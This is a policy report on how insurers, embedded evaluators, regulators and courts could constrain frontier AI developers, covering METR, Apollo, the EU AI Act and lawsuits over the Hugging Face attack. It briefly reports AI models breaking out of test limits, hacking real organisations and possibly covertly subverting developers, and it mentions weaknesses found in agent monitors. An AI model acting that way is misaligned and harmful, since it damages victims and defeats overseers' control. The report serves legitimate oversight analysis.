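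But Trout does not expect insurers to play this part unless the law changes. Ordinary policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks that matter most here. A developer can also go uninsured, and with more than $200 billion in hand, Anthropic could pay for many smaller accidents itself. An insurer that refused to cover a new model would leave the company with less protection but could not stop the release.

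Trout proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that covers a few large companies. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it owned and that covered no one else. If a model could not legally be sold without cover, the insurer could block its sale by refusing to cover it. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the idea, though he says the company did not fund the research.

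His preferred insurer is a mutual, which its customers own. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared the cost of one another's disasters, each would have a financial reason to object when another wanted to release a dangerous model. But they might also agree to be lenient with one another, or use the insurer to keep out smaller competitors. A single insurer would make such arrangements easier, so a government that granted it this power would also have to supervise it.

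## What evaluators, auditors and regulators can see and stop

Outsiders already examine frontier AI developers, some under contracts and some under statutes, and since October 2026 a few have worked from offices inside Anthropic. Very few of them could stop a model, even if their findings were alarming. An insurer could stop one only if a law made insurance compulsory.

### Five powers

An outside evaluator, auditor or regulator may be able to inspect a company's models and records, publish its findings, demand information the company would rather keep private, impose a fine, or block a training run or release. It constrains the company only if it can block training or release, or impose a fine large enough to affect the company's decisions.

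| Outside body | Source of its access | What it may do | Can it fine? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Contract | Look at agreed material; publish with Anthropic's approval | No | No |
| Apollo Research, an evaluator, at OpenAI | Contract | Look at agreed material; publish conclusions, though OpenAI may redact evidence | No | No |
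| METR at Anthropic | Contract | Look at most of what risk staff see; publish without approval | No | No |
| US and UK testing institutes | Voluntary agreements | Test models before release | No | No |
| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | State law | Check each year whether a developer follows the law | No | No |
| California's attorney general | State laws | Demand records and sue | Through a court | Only through a court |
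| European Commission | EU AI Act | Demand documents and access to models | Yes | Yes, in the EU |

A private contract could give an outsider the right to block a release, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have signed one.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who have employee-level access at a developer. Dario Amodei promised them in his September essay, and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI.

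Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

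The company cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms followed a hard negotiation. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they worried about exposing trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

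Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access once that review is finished.

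METR has already used its right to publish to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of the company's February risk report on AI systems that do AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse and badly framed, and its own research had shown that such answers tend to be poorly calibrated. The review did not oblige Anthropic to withdraw anything, but the company also gave METR the August report to review, and METR published its assessments of two sections on 20 October and 5 November.

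### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November and signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of the agreements at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
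| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second, broader assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

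Apollo's team of six will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not show it under strong tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The team will publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

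Apollo's weakest access is to OpenAI's employees. Its researchers may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they may report that it declined.

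Such rules could have hidden the most important facts about the Hugging Face break-in. The on-call staff who advised in June that the evaluation could continue were obvious people to interview, but a company embarrassed by their advice might have left them off the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that staff "help you find your blind spots". She also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

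These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A second Transluce project, planned for early 2027, would come closest because it would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

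Some employees may not speak openly even to approved assessors. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, said former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes his account of why he lost his job.

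By the start of December, METR was working inside Anthropic and had published reviews of the company's risk report. OpenAI had signed agreements and defined projects, but Apollo gave no start date when it described its work in mid-November. The new programme had not yet produced a report.

### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Anthropic has also named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator and will pay it directly. Nonprofits that take part are expected to use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Donations fund METR, though AI companies have also given it model access and free computing credits.

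A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Goodfire might once have failed to meet the standard too, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have turned the idea down.

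An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, and no law requires them to keep any. Apollo's and Transluce's projects with OpenAI end after a fixed period unless OpenAI agrees to another, so OpenAI could stop working with either without dismissing it. An evaluator that wants to return therefore has some reason to be tactful. If Anthropic expelled METR after a harsh report, the public would notice and the company would suffer some harm, but gradually narrowing METR's access would attract much less attention.

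### What a stronger arrangement would include

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out what embedded evaluators should be able to do. It was written in September, after the two chief executives had made their promises but before either company had published terms.

Outside groups have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, usually by sending questions to a model and studying its answers. This reveals little about whether the company's monitors work, whether its agents can escape their sandboxes or whether anyone reads the alerts. The argument for putting evaluators inside the company is that they can't check these things from outside.

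Two early trials support the argument. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. The investigation at OpenAI that summer was less satisfactory. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site, could not question the model involved, and had so many records to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

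Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators cover at least how a developer monitors its agents, what its security controls stop those agents from doing, and whether its models are aligned. The evaluators should see what internal risk staff or senior alignment researchers see, and a developer that refuses a request should explain why. Evaluators should work continuously, because a review of one month's systems is of little use for judging the next month's. They should also publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would tell readers whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

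The proposal would also make a named senior employee answer for the company's response to a bad finding. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. If everything else failed, evaluators would then take the most serious concerns to a government agency.

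This escalation route would help most at OpenAI, whose committee can halt a release but has few staff of its own to advise it on when to do so. At Anthropic, the same report would reach trustees who can act only by changing directors. The evaluators would not gain the power to stop anything at either company. A company could reject every recommendation and still comply fully by explaining why.

Charnock and colleagues address the likely objections. Evaluators may come across trade secrets by accident, so they suggest supervised work areas and waiting periods before an evaluator can join a competitor. A developer may also fear that evaluators will find something it could be sued over. Careful rules on publication can reduce that risk but not remove it. Evaluations also take up the time of the developer's own safety staff.

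### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's team to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell expects METR's six-person team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, and anything it doesn't reach to go unreviewed.

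The difference in powers between bank examiners and AI evaluators matters more than the difference in their numbers. Examiners at a large American national bank work for a federal agency funded by compulsory fees from banks, so a bank cannot save money or avoid criticism by choosing a cheaper or friendlier examiner. Examiners can require the bank to correct problems they find. If it does not, the agency can issue a formal order, fine the bank, remove its executives and, as a last resort, take away its licence. The bank takes each step more seriously because it knows what will follow. METR can publish critical reports on Anthropic, but it cannot force Anthropic to correct a problem.

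But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, so depositors and investors may learn of a weakness only after it has become a crisis. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that examiners had identified serious problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. The power to impose sanctions is useful only if supervisors use it, and publication at least lets other people apply pressure when they hesitate.

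Voluntary access can also begin much sooner than a statute. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision started by agreement among the banks and became binding only later. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models to study, along with the models' raw written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though no legislature had required it. If the companies had faced fines for whatever METR found, their lawyers might have kept METR out. Future regulators also learn from early access what to ask for, instead of having to guess.

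Voluntary schemes can prepare for a law, but they can also delay one, because a government that sees evaluators in place may decide it does not need to act. Donald Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". The case for starting with contracts is therefore much stronger if someone is also drafting a law.

### An evaluator with a veto

Giving METR the right to block Anthropic's releases would immediately make it a constraint on the company, but it would also give six people great power with little accountability. They would answer to METR and, indirectly, to its donors. Anthropic and its customers would have no obvious way to appeal if the six blocked a safe and useful model. Approving a dangerous model might ruin their reputations, but they would not be fined for it. Developers would also have a strong incentive to hire them, flatter them or press for their replacement.

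Outside testers make mistakes too. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which models exceeded the intended limits of cybersecurity tests, partly because of how the tests were set up. The incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations also began in a third party's test environment. A company that gives outsiders a model with lowered safeguards takes on some risk from weaknesses in their security as well as its own.

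A public agency is better suited to hold a veto, because legislators can change its powers and courts can review its orders. Those checks can come late, as Anthropic found when the Commerce Department kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. A possible compromise is to let evaluators impose a short delay, perhaps two weeks, while a board committee or a regulator decides, so that an evaluator's mistake would hold up a product for days rather than block it.

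### The White House accord and the testing institutes

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent assessment. CNBC quotes Trump as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no set penalty.

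The accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI said its agreements with the four assessors "support our commitments" under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI had already promised embedded evaluators on its own, in more generous terms. Mowshowitz suspects that by citing the accord instead of Altman's earlier pledge, OpenAI was moving to the weaker commitment.

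Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, test models directly by agreement with the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That is a good result for a body that cannot compel companies to act, but OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to fix the flaws. A finding that called for a six-month delay would be a harder test of CAISI's influence.

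In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before wider release, as the law firm Cravath (2026) reports. This too is voluntary, and how much it constrains developers depends on what else the government might do. Anthropic agreed to pre-release access that month, while an export-control order was keeping its models off the market.

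### What the statutes allow

The European Union has the strongest written powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission supervise developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses at any of these stages, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

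The European Commission's escalating powers over AI developers come close to those of a bank examiner, and they could support the same evaluators who now work under contract. METR already gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees frontier models. If the Commission appointed METR's staff as experts, a developer that shut them out would risk a fine.

However, the act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not have covered the unreleased prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A developer ordered to withdraw a model in Europe could also keep selling it elsewhere.

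| Law | Who enforces it | What triggers a penalty | Maximum fine | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforcement since August 2026) | European Commission | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, or refusing information, access or required measures | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | No reported fine or market restriction |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (since January 2026) | State attorney general | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, or to make required reports | $1 million per violation | Alleged breach, no reported fine |
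| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State attorney general | Similar failures, including late reports of safety incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Not yet in force |

These fines vary enormously relative to a developer's revenue. At its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic earned $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Three per cent of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' sales. The EU bases its fine on the previous financial year, so a fast-growing company would pay less than that, but still far more than either state could charge for a single violation. A company might accept California's fine as a cost of launching on time, but it would be much less likely to accept a European one for that reason.

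California's law relies mainly on disclosure. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the law gives no one the power to halt that use, even if an assessment is worrying.

Within weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first public allegation of a breach. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under the law.

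From 2028, Illinois's Senate Bill 315 will require large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to check independently whether they comply with the law's safety requirements. This requirement gives auditors a legal footing that METR lacks at Anthropic. However, the developer will still choose the auditor, and the audit will cover compliance, not whether the company's framework is strict enough. In the EU, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models.

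### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably harms a whole community, and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The reported claims rely on this much older law, not on Senate Bill 53 or the restructuring agreement.

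The choice makes sense if Bonta cares more about changing OpenAI's conduct than about fining it. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The order could force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. Such an order would bind the company during development, when the EU's powers are weakest.

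Bonta is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. If each incident were one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If the judge counted each Californian OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, it would owe $2.5 billion.

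OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found. It says it has published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards since. Both points may be true, and the second could weaken the case for an order, because a judge may see little reason to require what the company has already done. But an order would stop OpenAI from removing those safeguards without the judge's permission if they became expensive.

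### A lawsuit to freeze development

Four days before California sued, the advocacy groups Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Musk's AI business, in the same court. Their request goes much further than California's. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

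Their legal argument also rests on the Unfair Competition Law. The groups say the companies are creating a public nuisance, endangering computer systems and violating California's policy of promoting safe frontier AI. They quote the companies' executives on the chance of catastrophe, and cite a state law that bars developers from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, filed the complaint for them. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* quotes him as saying that companies must "match their rhetoric with action".

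Unlike Bonta, private groups suing under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. The four groups say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms from each company's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives the claim some support. But that case was about one insurer's policy, and a judge may hesitate to halt the main work of five companies under a statute about business practices.

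The proposed order also raises practical problems. A model can be better at mathematics and worse at hacking than the one before it, so somebody would have to decide what "more capable" means. If a company's current best model can be one it has not released, the order would leave the most worrying models in use. It would also preserve any lead one defendant has over the others. Developers outside the case, including those in China, could continue.

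Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. It would be easier to grant than a freeze because OpenAI could keep working under independent oversight. Eight states that sued in October want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

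Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, accepts that a pause has to define which work must stop, how anyone will check and what happens to a company that cheats. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models* reports that he thinks this requires government inspections and the authority to halt prohibited work. A court has that authority but doesn't have inspectors. If a judge ordered a freeze, the people best able to check it would probably come from METR and similar groups. The judge could give them the access to staff and internal messages that OpenAI's contracts withhold.
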